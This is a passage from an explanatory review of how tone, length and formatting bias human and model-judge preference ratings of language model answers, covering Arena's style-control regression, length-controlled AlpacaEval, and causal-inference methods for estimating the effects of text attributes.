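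Hosking and colleagues' own figures are less precise than the crowdworkers'. Their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 errors in 57 assertive ones. The shortfall was about 17 points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a 95% margin of 15 points either way by a rough calculation, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not. They could also see the tone of the answers they were checking, and may have searched the assertive ones harder. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

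The researchers thought complex language might make a writer seem knowledgeable and the content seem true, but crowdworkers marked factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex answers.

Readers need no outside knowledge to notice repetition, unlike many factual errors. The authors found it in 10.5% of assertive answers, about twice the rate without an instruction, while the rate crowdworkers reported fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. Raters can rely on a cue when they can't check a fact, but that doesn't explain why they would miss repetition. Carelessness or a favourable overall impression would explain it better, although 10.5% of this sample is only about six answers.

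### An instruction that changed too much

The cautious instruction changed more than the tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% of outputs. The answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims, and Hosking and colleagues attribute the lower rate of real errors to this. These are off-target changes, meaning unintended changes in other attributes when someone edits or generates a text to alter one.

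One of their examples is a request for a sloe gin recipe. Without an instruction, a Cohere model gave a recipe with 500 grams of sloes and advised pricking each one with a pin. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a different sloe gin recipe, with half a cup of berries boiled in sugar and water. A rater comparing the three responses would be comparing different information as well as different levels of confidence.

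Leaving out refusals makes the remaining answers easier to compare but can bias the comparison. If the cautious instruction led models to refuse the requests they were most likely to get wrong, the remaining answers would contain fewer errors for that reason alone. Hosking and colleagues report that including refusals doesn't change their conclusions much, which is reassuring about the overall pattern. But refusals contain few factual claims, so including them doesn't show what errors the missing answers would have contained.

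The experiment still gives good evidence about the effect of the instruction as a whole, whichever part of it was responsible. A developer who told these models to be assertive should expect crowdworkers to report fewer factual errors, but the authors found no sign in their checks that the models would actually make fewer. Crowdworkers' error reports are therefore a poor way to compare the accuracy of two models that differ in tone.

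The experiment can't show that assertive wording made people more trusting. Assertive answers may contain more claims, and a rater who spends the same few minutes on every answer would then check a smaller share of the claims. That rater would miss more errors even if tone didn't affect their trust. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to keep the claims the same and change only how firmly the answer states them.

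### Assertiveness and overall quality

Assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity ratings at 0.53. Different people rated overall quality and these two attributes, so a halo effect within a single rater can't explain the correlations, but an impression that most people share could. Unintended changes to the text could also produce the correlation, since a cautious non-answer will score low on both assertiveness and quality.

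The wording of the scale is another reason for doubt. The item's heading was "Persuasiveness" and its question was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" Calling an answer persuasive is already praise, so part of the correlation may come from overlapping meanings. Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine the causal direction, because good answers may also seem assertive.

The link between assertiveness and quality varied somewhat between models. At the same rated quality, Cohere's largest model sounded less assertive than Meta's Llama 2. Some answers are therefore good but modest, and a researcher could collect more of them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality, but they call this evidence preliminary because the models also differ in other ways.

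### Answers to the wrong request

In an earlier experiment in the same study, crowdworkers saw some answers that the model had written for a different request. They correctly rated these mismatched answers lower than the other answer on the screen more than 97% of the time, and correctly marked them down for relevance. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't make it false or self-contradictory.

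Hosking and colleagues suggest that people quickly decided the answer was bad and then judged the separate errors accordingly, which would be a halo effect. The factuality ratings have another possible explanation. Raters were told to judge factual errors regardless of the request, but some may have followed ordinary usage, in which a true statement can be an incorrect answer to a question. This can't explain the extra contradictions, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the question, so the contradiction results are better evidence of a halo effect.

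### What 1,396 people said they wanted

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests whether people reward the qualities they say matter to them. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important various attributes of AI responses, including factuality, creativity and safety, were to them. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and they scored each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

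Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response. They designed seven as text proxies for the surveyed attributes. For factuality, the proxy was the density of numbers and capitalised words. The other five features, including length and refusal language, measured things the survey had not asked about.

Length had the strongest association with the scores. With the other features held fixed, responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, and in refusal language with 2.14 fewer. The association with length fell to 1.84 points later in the conversations, when participants compared two responses from the same model. These associations cannot be read as effects, because useful content that none of the twelve features measures could confound them.

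People also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, with a standardised association of 0.09. The association for the factuality proxy, which counts numbers and capitalised words, was only 0.01. Both associations are small, but the second suggests that the proxy hardly measures what people mean by "factual and informative".

Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also rewarded it more. They measured each attribute in three ways:

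| How the attribute was measured | Extra weight from people who prioritised it (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Text proxy designed for the attribute | 0.00 (0.09) |
| All twelve features, weighted to predict people's perceptions | 0.33 (0.14) |
| Other people's average perception of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 (0.23) |

The weights are in rating points, averaged over the seven attributes. People who valued factuality more tended to favour responses from models that other participants found factual. With the text proxies alone, people's stated priorities would have seemed unrelated to what they reward.

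### Why the answer depended on the measure

The match improved when the measure changed. People may have limited insight into what drives their ratings, but that alone can't explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues think it plausible that the text proxies measured the attributes badly. This fits the lens model, in which a person's priority is about a quality they perceive, and any single feature is only one cue to that quality.

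General quality is a rival explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation. People who found a model factual usually found it helpful and fluent too, and the averages for different attributes correlated at 0.92 across the 21 models. Participants who put factuality first might just be stricter judges who reward good models of every kind. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed what all seven attributes had in common. The remaining differences still matched people's priorities, though with a smaller coefficient of 0.29. When they paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of analysis.

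The perception-based measure also averages over many people, so it contains less random error than a single text feature and could match priorities better even if it were no closer to what people have in mind. Participants also described only the response they liked best in each conversation, so each model's average reflects its winning responses. The combination of twelve features predicted new participants' perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. The gap between this combination and the perception-based measure could be due to chance.

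Preferences also varied with the request. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in others, so even one person's preference for length has no single value.

Despite these doubts, the study is a warning about negative results. A researcher who finds that a text proxy for factuality doesn't affect ratings has learned something about the proxy, but still doesn't know whether raters respond to perceived or real factuality.

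### What raters' reasons can show

Many studies also ask raters to explain their choices. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated how well their favourite response did on each attribute and how important that attribute had been in choosing it. The two ratings were closely related. Someone who thought the response was creative was more likely to give creativity as a reason, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association between the importance ratings and length was 0.045, and fell to 0.026 once the analysis included the performance ratings.

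The reasons raters gave were also fairly specific. Perceived creativity was a much better predictor than perceived safety of whether raters cited creativity as a reason, and the same held for the other attributes. A rater's stated reason is therefore decent evidence of how they saw the response, at least by the time they were asked.

It is much weaker evidence that the perception caused the choice. Participants gave their reasons after the whole conversation, alongside their ratings of the response's performance, and they might have described the response favourably because they had already chosen it. Chen and colleagues discuss another 1977 paper, in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their judgments with plausible theories of what should have influenced them. Such explanations are correct when the theory is correct. Chen and colleagues also cite later research showing that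 people can give reasons for choices they never made.

A rater's stated reason is even weaker evidence of which feature of the text produced the perception. Suppose someone picks the longer of two responses "because it was more informative". That impression may be sincere, and may even have decided the choice, but it could still have come mostly from the length. Someone studying length bias would therefore be wrong to take the explanation as evidence that length played no part.

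In their written feedback, some participants asked for shorter responses and others for more detail. Those who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. By contrast, participants' relative priorities among the seven surveyed attributes did not predict the weight they gave to length. The automatic rules for finding requests in the feedback missed most of the indirect ones, so the study doesn't provide a reliable count of how many people wanted shorter responses.

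Testing the reason raters give for a choice requires an experiment. If raters say they chose an answer for its accuracy, a researcher could show the same pair to new raters and tell half of them that a specialist had found both answers equally accurate. A lower win rate for the answer among the raters told this would suggest that perceived accuracy had contributed to the choice. Testing whether length had made the answer seem accurate would take a different experiment, which varied the answer's length and asked raters how accurate it seemed.

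## Controlling for style in a regression

Experiments like these need new texts and new raters, but most analysts have only records of past votes. They usually use regression to separate attributes in those records.

The best-known example is the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced "style control". LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains that one model may be accurate but terse, while another is less accurate but writes long, attractively formatted answers, and that a single ranking mixes substance with style.

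### Four extra terms

The ordinary leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a strength β for each model in place of a score for each answer. Style control adds four terms to it:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

The four *z*'s are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The regression estimates the γ's, or style coefficients, together with the strengths. When the answers match on all four features, the extra terms are zero and only β_A − β_B remains, so the new ranking orders the models by their predicted results at equal style.

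Each *z* is a relative difference,

(x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B),

which LMSYS then normalises so that the coefficients are comparable. Before that last step, 520 tokens against 500 counts as a difference of only 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33.

LMSYS ran the regression with different sets of features:

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
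| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time between equally strong models. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Answers with lists are often longer, so much of the list coefficient reflects length when the regression leaves length out. The length coefficient may likewise reflect something that none of the four features measures.

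Some models moved a long way in the ranking:

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Grok-2 mini fell nine places when the regression controlled for either length or formatting alone, but only twelve when it controlled for both, because the two overlap. Several models shared sixth place before these controls, so the shifts in rank may exaggerate the shifts in score.

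### What Arena controls for now

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues on the Arena team, broadened the definition of style to include the number of emojis and the tone of the response, which a Gemini model classified on five levels from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.043 for a negative tone and almost zero for emojis. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

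The team planned to add sentiment control to every category soon, but it doesn't seem to have become part of the standard method. When LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, released 140,000 conversations in July 2025, the data for style control consisted of token and formatting counts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry on sentiment or emojis from July 2025 to October 2026. Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. In August 2025, it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search after noticing that style had different effects there.

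Arena has since added other terms to the regression. In May 2026 it began counting votes from conversations already under way, and found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier replies. It added a term for each effect. If the site assigns sides at random, the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, so an advantage for the left must be a bias. The advantage for models from the same organisation is harder to interpret. LMArena had found that Gemini models did better when the preceding reply came from another Gemini model. They may write better continuations of such conversations, in which case the extra term removes some real quality from their scores.

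### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, applies a similar regression to a model judge. It compares every model with one fixed baseline on the same set of instructions. The regression has a term for the model, a term for the difficulty of the instruction and a term for length, for which LMSYS gives the formula

tanh((length_A − length_B) / σ),

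where σ is the standard deviation of the differences in length. The tanh function levels off. It is 0.76 for a lead of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two, and never more than 1, so beyond a certain point extra length makes almost no difference to the prediction. Unlike Arena's measure, it treats a lead of 20 tokens the same whether the answers are long or short. To get a corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

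"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" reported that correcting for length raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had no style control at the time, so the correction brought the judge's rankings closer to rankings based on people's uncorrected votes. This suggests that the judge had responded to length more than people did, but it doesn't show how much of the longer answers' advantage was undeserved.

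### Losing half the credit

Controlling for length can also penalise a model for being informative. Suppose raters care only about information, and model A gives on average one unit more of it than model B, though the gap varies from question to question. The difference in length between two answers equals the difference in information plus random padding, which averages zero and varies as much as the difference in information. Raters ignore the padding, so A's true advantage is 1.

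The analyst has measured length but not information. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the analyst can observe how strongly raters prefer one answer, and not just which answer won. If V is the variance of the information difference, and also of the padding, then

length coefficient = Cov(information, length) / Var(length) = V / (V + V) = 0.5.

A's answers are one unit longer on average, so the regression attributes 0.5 of A's advantage to length and leaves 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 as A's strength. This halves A's estimated strength, even though no rater cared about length.

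The 0.5 is still correct for questions where both answers are equally long. A's answer is usually one unit longer, so when the lengths are equal, A must have a smaller lead in information than usual, less padding than usual, or both. On average, each accounts for half of the difference, so A leads by only 0.5 on those questions.

How much credit A loses depends on how closely length tracks information:

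| Variance of padding, relative to information | Length coefficient | A's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Controlling for length distorts the comparison most when length is the best guide to quality. When there is no padding, the control removes all of A's advantage.

A second group of raters might instead like length for its own sake. For them, each extra unit of length adds half a unit of preference, and A is also half a unit more accurate on average, whatever the length of its answers. The regression again gives length a coefficient of 0.5 and A a strength of 0.5, and this time both figures are right. If all the differences follow normal distributions and the accuracy difference has a variance of V/2, the two groups of raters produce the same pattern of lengths and preferences, so no one could tell them apart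 by analysing those records.

### Confounder, mediator or proxy

LMSYS describes length as a possible confounder, but notes that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". In the strict sense, length can't confound a comparison between models on Arena, because the site chooses the models before they write anything. But it can confound the effect of another attribute. If longer answers include more citations, and raters like longer answers, citations will seem to win votes even if nobody cares about them. Holding length fixed removes that false effect.

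If a model wins votes because it writes longer answers, length is a mediator. Controlling for length then suits a reader who wants to discount its effect, but not one who wants to predict which model people will choose.

In the first example with models A and B, length was a proxy for information, which the analyst hadn't measured. Controlling for a proxy removes part of the effect of whatever it stands for.

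Length can play all three roles in the same dataset. Which one dominates depends on what made the answers long and what raters noticed in them, and a table of votes and word counts contains neither. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and doesn't account for a possible positive correlation between length and substantive quality. It gives the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it works through the steps of a reasoning question. The group said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

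The length coefficient also comes mainly from variation within each model's responses, but Arena uses it to correct for typical length differences between models. The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, which absorbs most of the effect of its usual length. The coefficient therefore depends mainly on what happens when a model writes more or less than usual against a given opponent. The two kinds of variation may have different causes. A model may write more than usual because a question has several parts, whereas one developer's models may be wordier than another's because of how the developer trained them.

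Controlling for loading time raises the same doubts. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes this control because users tended to prefer the slower answer, even with length and formatting held fixed. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but adds that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. If some answers are slower because the model did more useful work, the control penalises that work. With loading time as the only control, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh.

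Tone can be a proxy for following instructions. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, very negative responses beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. They think this is because some users ask for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me". A savage reply is a good answer to that request, so a regression that controls for tone also removes some of the effect of doing what the user asked.

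### Citations in scientific answers

Regressions with more attributes are also harder to interpret, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study analysed two collections of answers to scientific questions. In SciArena, 102 researchers gave preferences on 12,249 pairs of answers from 23 models. ResearchQA had 169 usable pairs, all from the same two models, judged by annotators from a pool of 31 with PhD-level expertise.

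The analysis used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates average effects while allowing for differences between groups, such as models or subjects. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed by when its lead on an attribute grew by one standard deviation.

| Attribute | SciArena, human votes | ResearchQA, human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
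| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content not in the other answer | +4.2 | not significant |

The negative coefficient in the second row mostly reflects citing the same sources repeatedly in a text of the same length, so it does not show that adding a citation loses votes in general. The regression holds diversity fixed, as measured by the Shannon index, which rises when an answer spreads its citations over more sources. An answer that cites four sources once each has an index of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four sources three times each, although it has twelve citations instead of four. Citing a fifth source would raise both the number of citations and their diversity, and the coefficients for these have opposite signs.

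Length had no clear association with human preference in one collection and a very large one in the other. Hou and colleagues suggest that the annotators, procedures and types of comparison differed. The regressions also differed. SciArena's included terms for the models that wrote the answers, but ResearchQA's didn't, because the same two models wrote every pair. If one of those models usually wrote longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of that model's other strengths.

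Hou and colleagues checked whether the attributes were too closely correlated and found that every variance inflation factor was below 2. This is reassuring about the precision of the estimates, but the check can't detect an important attribute that the regression leaves out. They describe their results as correlations and do not claim a causal effect on preference. They also point out that a model judge can learn to rely on a feature whether or not it is causal.

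They also ran a small experiment on model judges, changing the reference list but not the answer. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones, or scrambling the words of the titles, made all four judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose the answer. Random wrong years in the past reduced that likelihood more than impossible years in the future did, so the judges were responding to the references but not necessarily checking whether they were valid.

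### Clinicians' votes and clinical safety

A regression can also make two groups of attributes look like competing explanations when they mostly overlap. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied 26,804 comparisons that more than 700 clinicians made between medical answers. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. In 5,168 of the comparisons, both answers had the necessary ratings and text features.

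They predicted the votes from different groups of attributes and measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the attributes don't help and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty.

| Attributes in the regression | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing, or referring the patient to urgent care or a specialist | 0.0002 |
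| All of these | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, and conclude that they outweigh safety. The difference in fit between the surface features (0.588) and the safety ratings (0.551) is weak support for that conclusion. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the fit by at most 0.18, and doing the reverse raises it by at most 0.14, so each group explains most of what the other explains.

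Completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can make an answer dangerous. The clinician who cast the vote also rated both answers, so a halo effect could have linked the vote to all of the ratings.

Elhassan and colleagues describe the association between preference and the safety criteria as negative. Their figures for individual votes show a strong positive one:

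| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated the same | Rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Clinicians chose the answer they rated as more accurate about 97% of the time. The comparison between whole models is less clear. Among shorter responses, a model's preference score correlated at 0.62 with its accuracy and 0.25 with its harmlessness. Among longer responses, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.14. With only about a dozen models, −0.14 is indistinguishable from zero. The tasks also differed between models, and some models had to interpret heart traces, which most got wrong.

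The study does support a more modest warning, that the preferred model may not be the safest. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest preference score but failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the model in second place. A vote shows which of two answers a clinician prefers, and both may be unsafe. Elhassan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting failure rates separately from preference, which is sensible whatever caused the votes.

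### Rankings at equal style

Style control describes how models compare when their answers are about equally long and similarly formatted. This comparison is useful even without a causal interpretation. Someone choosing a model for an app that shows only short, unformatted text may care more about it than about the overall ranking. A model that drops sharply in the ranking under style control also deserves a closer look, because its votes may depend on padding or on useful detail. Only reading the answers or running an experiment would show which.

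The regression's estimates are less reliable for a model whose answers are nearly always longer than its rivals', because few of its comparisons involve answers of similar length. The coefficients are also averages over many kinds of request, so they may not fit a particular use.

The equal-style ranking doesn't predict the effect of shortening a model's answers. In the example with models A and B, the regression predicts that cutting A's answers by one unit of length would leave it with an advantage of 0.5. But A would keep its full advantage of 1 if the developer cut only padding, and would lose all of it if the developer cut only information. A length penalty during training carries the same risk, since the model might learn to make either cut.

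If an analyst could measure the information in each answer and add it to the regression, the effect of information would no longer be credited to length. In the first example, the length coefficient would fall to zero and A would get full credit for being informative. But long answers can also differ from short ones in their examples, organisation and tone, so the analyst would need to control for much more of the text than a handful of counts can capture.

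## Adjusting for the rest of the text

A language model can convert a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a representation, which reflects the text's topic, tone, organisation and much else. An analyst could put these numbers into a regression in place of a few style features. In principle, this would hold all the text's other qualities fixed without the analyst having to list them.

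Unfortunately, the full text also contains the attribute under study. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether writing politely gets an email answered sooner. People may be more polite about some topics than others, and topic also affects how soon they get a reply, so topic is a confounder. The writer's skill may be another. Both show in the email, so it seems sensible to adjust for the whole email. But anyone who knows every word of an email also knows whether it is polite:

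P(polite | full text) = 0 or 1.

Overlap requires that the probability of a text having the attribute, given everything the analyst adjusts for, is strictly between zero and one. No two emails have exactly the same words but differ in politeness, so an analyst who adjusts for all the words has nothing left to compare. Any solution has to adjust for the information that could confound the comparison and leave out the information that only reveals the attribute.

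### Two predictions in place of a text

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) divides a text into parts according to what influenced them. Some words depend only on how polite the writer is being, such as a closing "thank you". Some depend only on other factors, such as the topic. Others depend on both, such as the way a customer describes a company's mistake. The words that depend only on politeness can't confound anything, so the analyst can discard them. It may then be impossible to tell from the remaining text whether the email was polite, which would restore overlap.

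Nobody has to mark these parts by hand. The method has four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with one predictor for polite texts and another for rude ones. (A single predictor could ignore the politeness label, because the text already reveals it.)
2. Record both predictions for every text, whatever its actual tone.
3. Estimate how likely a text is to be polite from those two numbers alone.
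4. Compare polite and rude texts, using the predictions and the probabilities together to correct for the confounders.

An invented set of 1,000 complaints shows why two numbers can be enough to adjust for the rest of a text. Some of the complaints are easy to resolve and others are hard, and people with hard ones tend to write more politely.

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 complaints, 80 prompt replies (80%) | 400 complaints, 280 prompt replies (70%) |
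| Hard | 400 complaints, 200 prompt replies (50%) | 100 complaints, 40 prompt replies (40%) |

Overall, 56% of the polite complaints and 64% of the rude ones get a prompt reply. Politeness therefore seems to reduce the chance of a prompt reply, although it adds ten points for easy and hard complaints alike. Good predictors would give every easy complaint, regardless of its actual tone, a 70% chance of a prompt reply if rude and an 80% chance if polite. They would give every hard complaint 40% and 50%. Each pair of predictions then shows how hard the complaint is but not whether it is polite, so comparing polite and rude complaints that have the same pair gives the correct ten points.

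The quantity that Gui and Veitch estimate is a controlled direct effect, averaged over the polite texts:

CDE = E[ E(Y | rest, polite) − E(Y | rest, rude) ].

The rest of the text includes words that depend on both politeness and other things. If politeness leads a customer to describe the mistake more calmly, and the calm description gets the reply, the estimate leaves out that benefit. It therefore covers less than the full effect of persuading customers to write politely.

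The result depends on several assumptions. The text must contain everything that influences both politeness and the outcome, which would be false if long-standing customers wrote more politely and also got faster service because of their account history. Readers must perceive politeness exactly when writers intend it. The rest of the text must leave the tone uncertain. Finally, purely polite phrases must affect the reply only by making the complaint polite. The predictor for rude complaints is trained only on rude ones, so its prediction for a polite complaint is useful only if it does not depend on the polite phrases.

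### Complaints to a financial regulator

Combining the predictions with the probabilities makes the method less sensitive to errors in either. The error in the final estimate depends roughly on the product of the two errors, so if each is about 0.1, together they contribute about 0.01. Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Their 95% confidence intervals contained it in only 57% to 87% of the simulations, depending on the setting, but intervals based on the outcome predictions alone contained it in at most 2%.

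They then analysed real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The outcome was whether the customer got a response within 15 days.

| Method | Estimated effect of politeness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −3.8 points | −6.8 to −0.7 |
| Outcome predictions only | +19.5 points | 19.1 to 19.9 |
| Predictions and probabilities | +20.0 points | 17.1 to 22.9 |

Adjustment reversed the sign, as it did in the invented complaints. Gui and Veitch note that the positive effect matches intuition, but nobody knows the true effect, and 20 points seems a large effect for politeness. The close agreement between the two adjusted estimates is weak support, because both rely on the same kind of outcome predictions. Given the simulations, the last interval is probably too narrow as well.

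### Isolated effects

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, ask how much an estimate could be wrong if the representation misses something. They call the attribute the focal language and everything else in the text the non-focal language. The isolated effect is the average difference that the attribute makes over variations of the non-focal language:

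τ = E[Y(1, rest) − Y(0, rest)],

where "rest" has the same distribution in both terms. They contrast this with the natural effect, which lets the rest vary as it usually does. In film scripts, for example, humour tends to come with optimism, so the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of optimism.

The analyst can average the effect over the whole collection of texts or over only the texts that have the attribute, as in Gui and Veitch's estimate, and the two averages can differ. If hedging reduces an answer's votes on medical questions but not on cooking questions, and most hedged answers are medical, the average over hedged answers will show a larger reduction. That average also requires less overlap, because each kind of hedged answer needs an unhedged counterpart, but unhedged answers don't need hedged counterparts.

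Lin and colleagues weight the texts so that the rest of the text has the same distribution whether or not a text has the quality being studied. If only one in twenty complete answers is short, each short one counts twenty times in an average over the whole collection. They combine the weights with predictions of the outcome, and the estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

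Both depend on a representation of the non-focal language, and every representation leaves something out. If the missing part is related to both the attribute and the outcome, the estimate suffers from omitted-variable bias. Style control, for example, has this problem when it leaves out how informative an answer is.

### Fidelity against overlap

A richer representation leaves out less, but it also makes the attribute easier to predict. Lin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity, which is how well the representation helps to predict the outcome, and overlap. They measure fidelity by σ², the mean squared error of the outcome predictions, and overlap by ν², the mean of the squared weights. Lower is better for both. The bias then has a limit:

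|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

The last two terms describe how much the omitted text would add to the outcome predictions and to the weights. The analyst has to choose their values because the calculation doesn't include that text. Dividing the size of the estimated effect by σν gives a robustness value, which is how large C_Y × C_D would have to be before the bias could account for the whole effect.

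Suppose an attribute appears to raise an answer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and σ is 0.5. If every text had the same probability p of having the attribute, then for an average over the whole collection, ν² would be 1 / (p(1 − p)).

| Probability of having the attribute | ν | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 0.04 |

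With probabilities near 0 or 1, even a minor omission could therefore explain the whole 20 points.

Lin and colleagues tested the trade-off on Amazon reviews, with simulated "helpful" vote counts that depended on ten categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category at a time while controlling for between two and nine of the others. Controlling for more categories generally brought the estimates closer to the truth, but adding relevant controls can also make an estimate worse. In a version with more complicated outcomes, once the analysis controlled for more than six categories, overlap deteriorated and the estimated effect of internet slang began to move away from the true value, although its interval still included that value.

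They ran a test on real data, using Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. They estimated which drug made people more likely to lose over 5% of their body weight and compared the answer with a clinical trial. They tried 11 representations of the posts, from simple word categories to language-model representations. All of the 95% intervals included both the trial's result and zero, so the experiment can't show which representation worked best. But compressing two of the larger representations to 200 numbers improved overlap and moved both estimates into the range the trial supports.

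This experiment tested adjustment for text, not readers' reactions to it, because the posts recorded only which drug people took and how much weight they lost. Lin and colleagues hid some information, such as body weights and drug names, to see how much an omission of that size could matter. In the representation they examined, the bias it could cause was too small to reverse the sign of the estimate. This is a useful benchmark if the unknown omissions are no more important than the ones they hid.

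### Reading the representation from the model that wrote the text

In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) have an open language model generate the texts, or repeat existing ones word for word, and record the internal numbers from which the model produced each text. If the model always picks its most likely next word, these numbers determine the text completely, so the researcher doesn't have to train a second model to represent it. In practice, Imai and Nakamura keep only the 4,096 numbers that Llama 3 8B computes for the last token, so some information may still be lost.

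A complete representation of the text also determines the attribute, so the analyst can't adjust for all of it. Imai and Nakamura train a small network to reduce the representation to a "deconfounder", which needs to keep only what helps predict the outcome once the attribute is known. They then estimate the probability of the attribute from the deconfounder alone.

They consider this order essential. Gui and Veitch added a component to their network that learns to predict the attribute during training, to keep the network from discarding confounders. Imai and Nakamura object that such training also tends to make a network retain whatever reveals the attribute. This is an example of treatment leakage, in which information about the attribute gets into the variables meant to represent everything else.

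Leakage can occur even through two predictions. In the invented complaints, suppose the predictor for rude texts gives 70.1% for every polite easy complaint and 70.0% for every rude one. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it reveals the tone of every easy complaint, so the estimated probabilities become 0 and 1 again.

### Voters and military service

Imai and Nakamura compared the methods on an experiment in which 1,886 people read biographies of American congressional candidates and rated their feelings about each from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The attribute was military background, but the biographies also differed in many other ways. For example, one candidate who had served in the army had also attended Yale and Harvard Law School, while one without military service had trained as a printer and had two well-known abolitionist brothers.

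Only 362 of the 5,291 ratings were of biographies with a military background.

| Method | Estimated effect on the rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura's | +4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Outcome predictions only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| Gui and Veitch's | +45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

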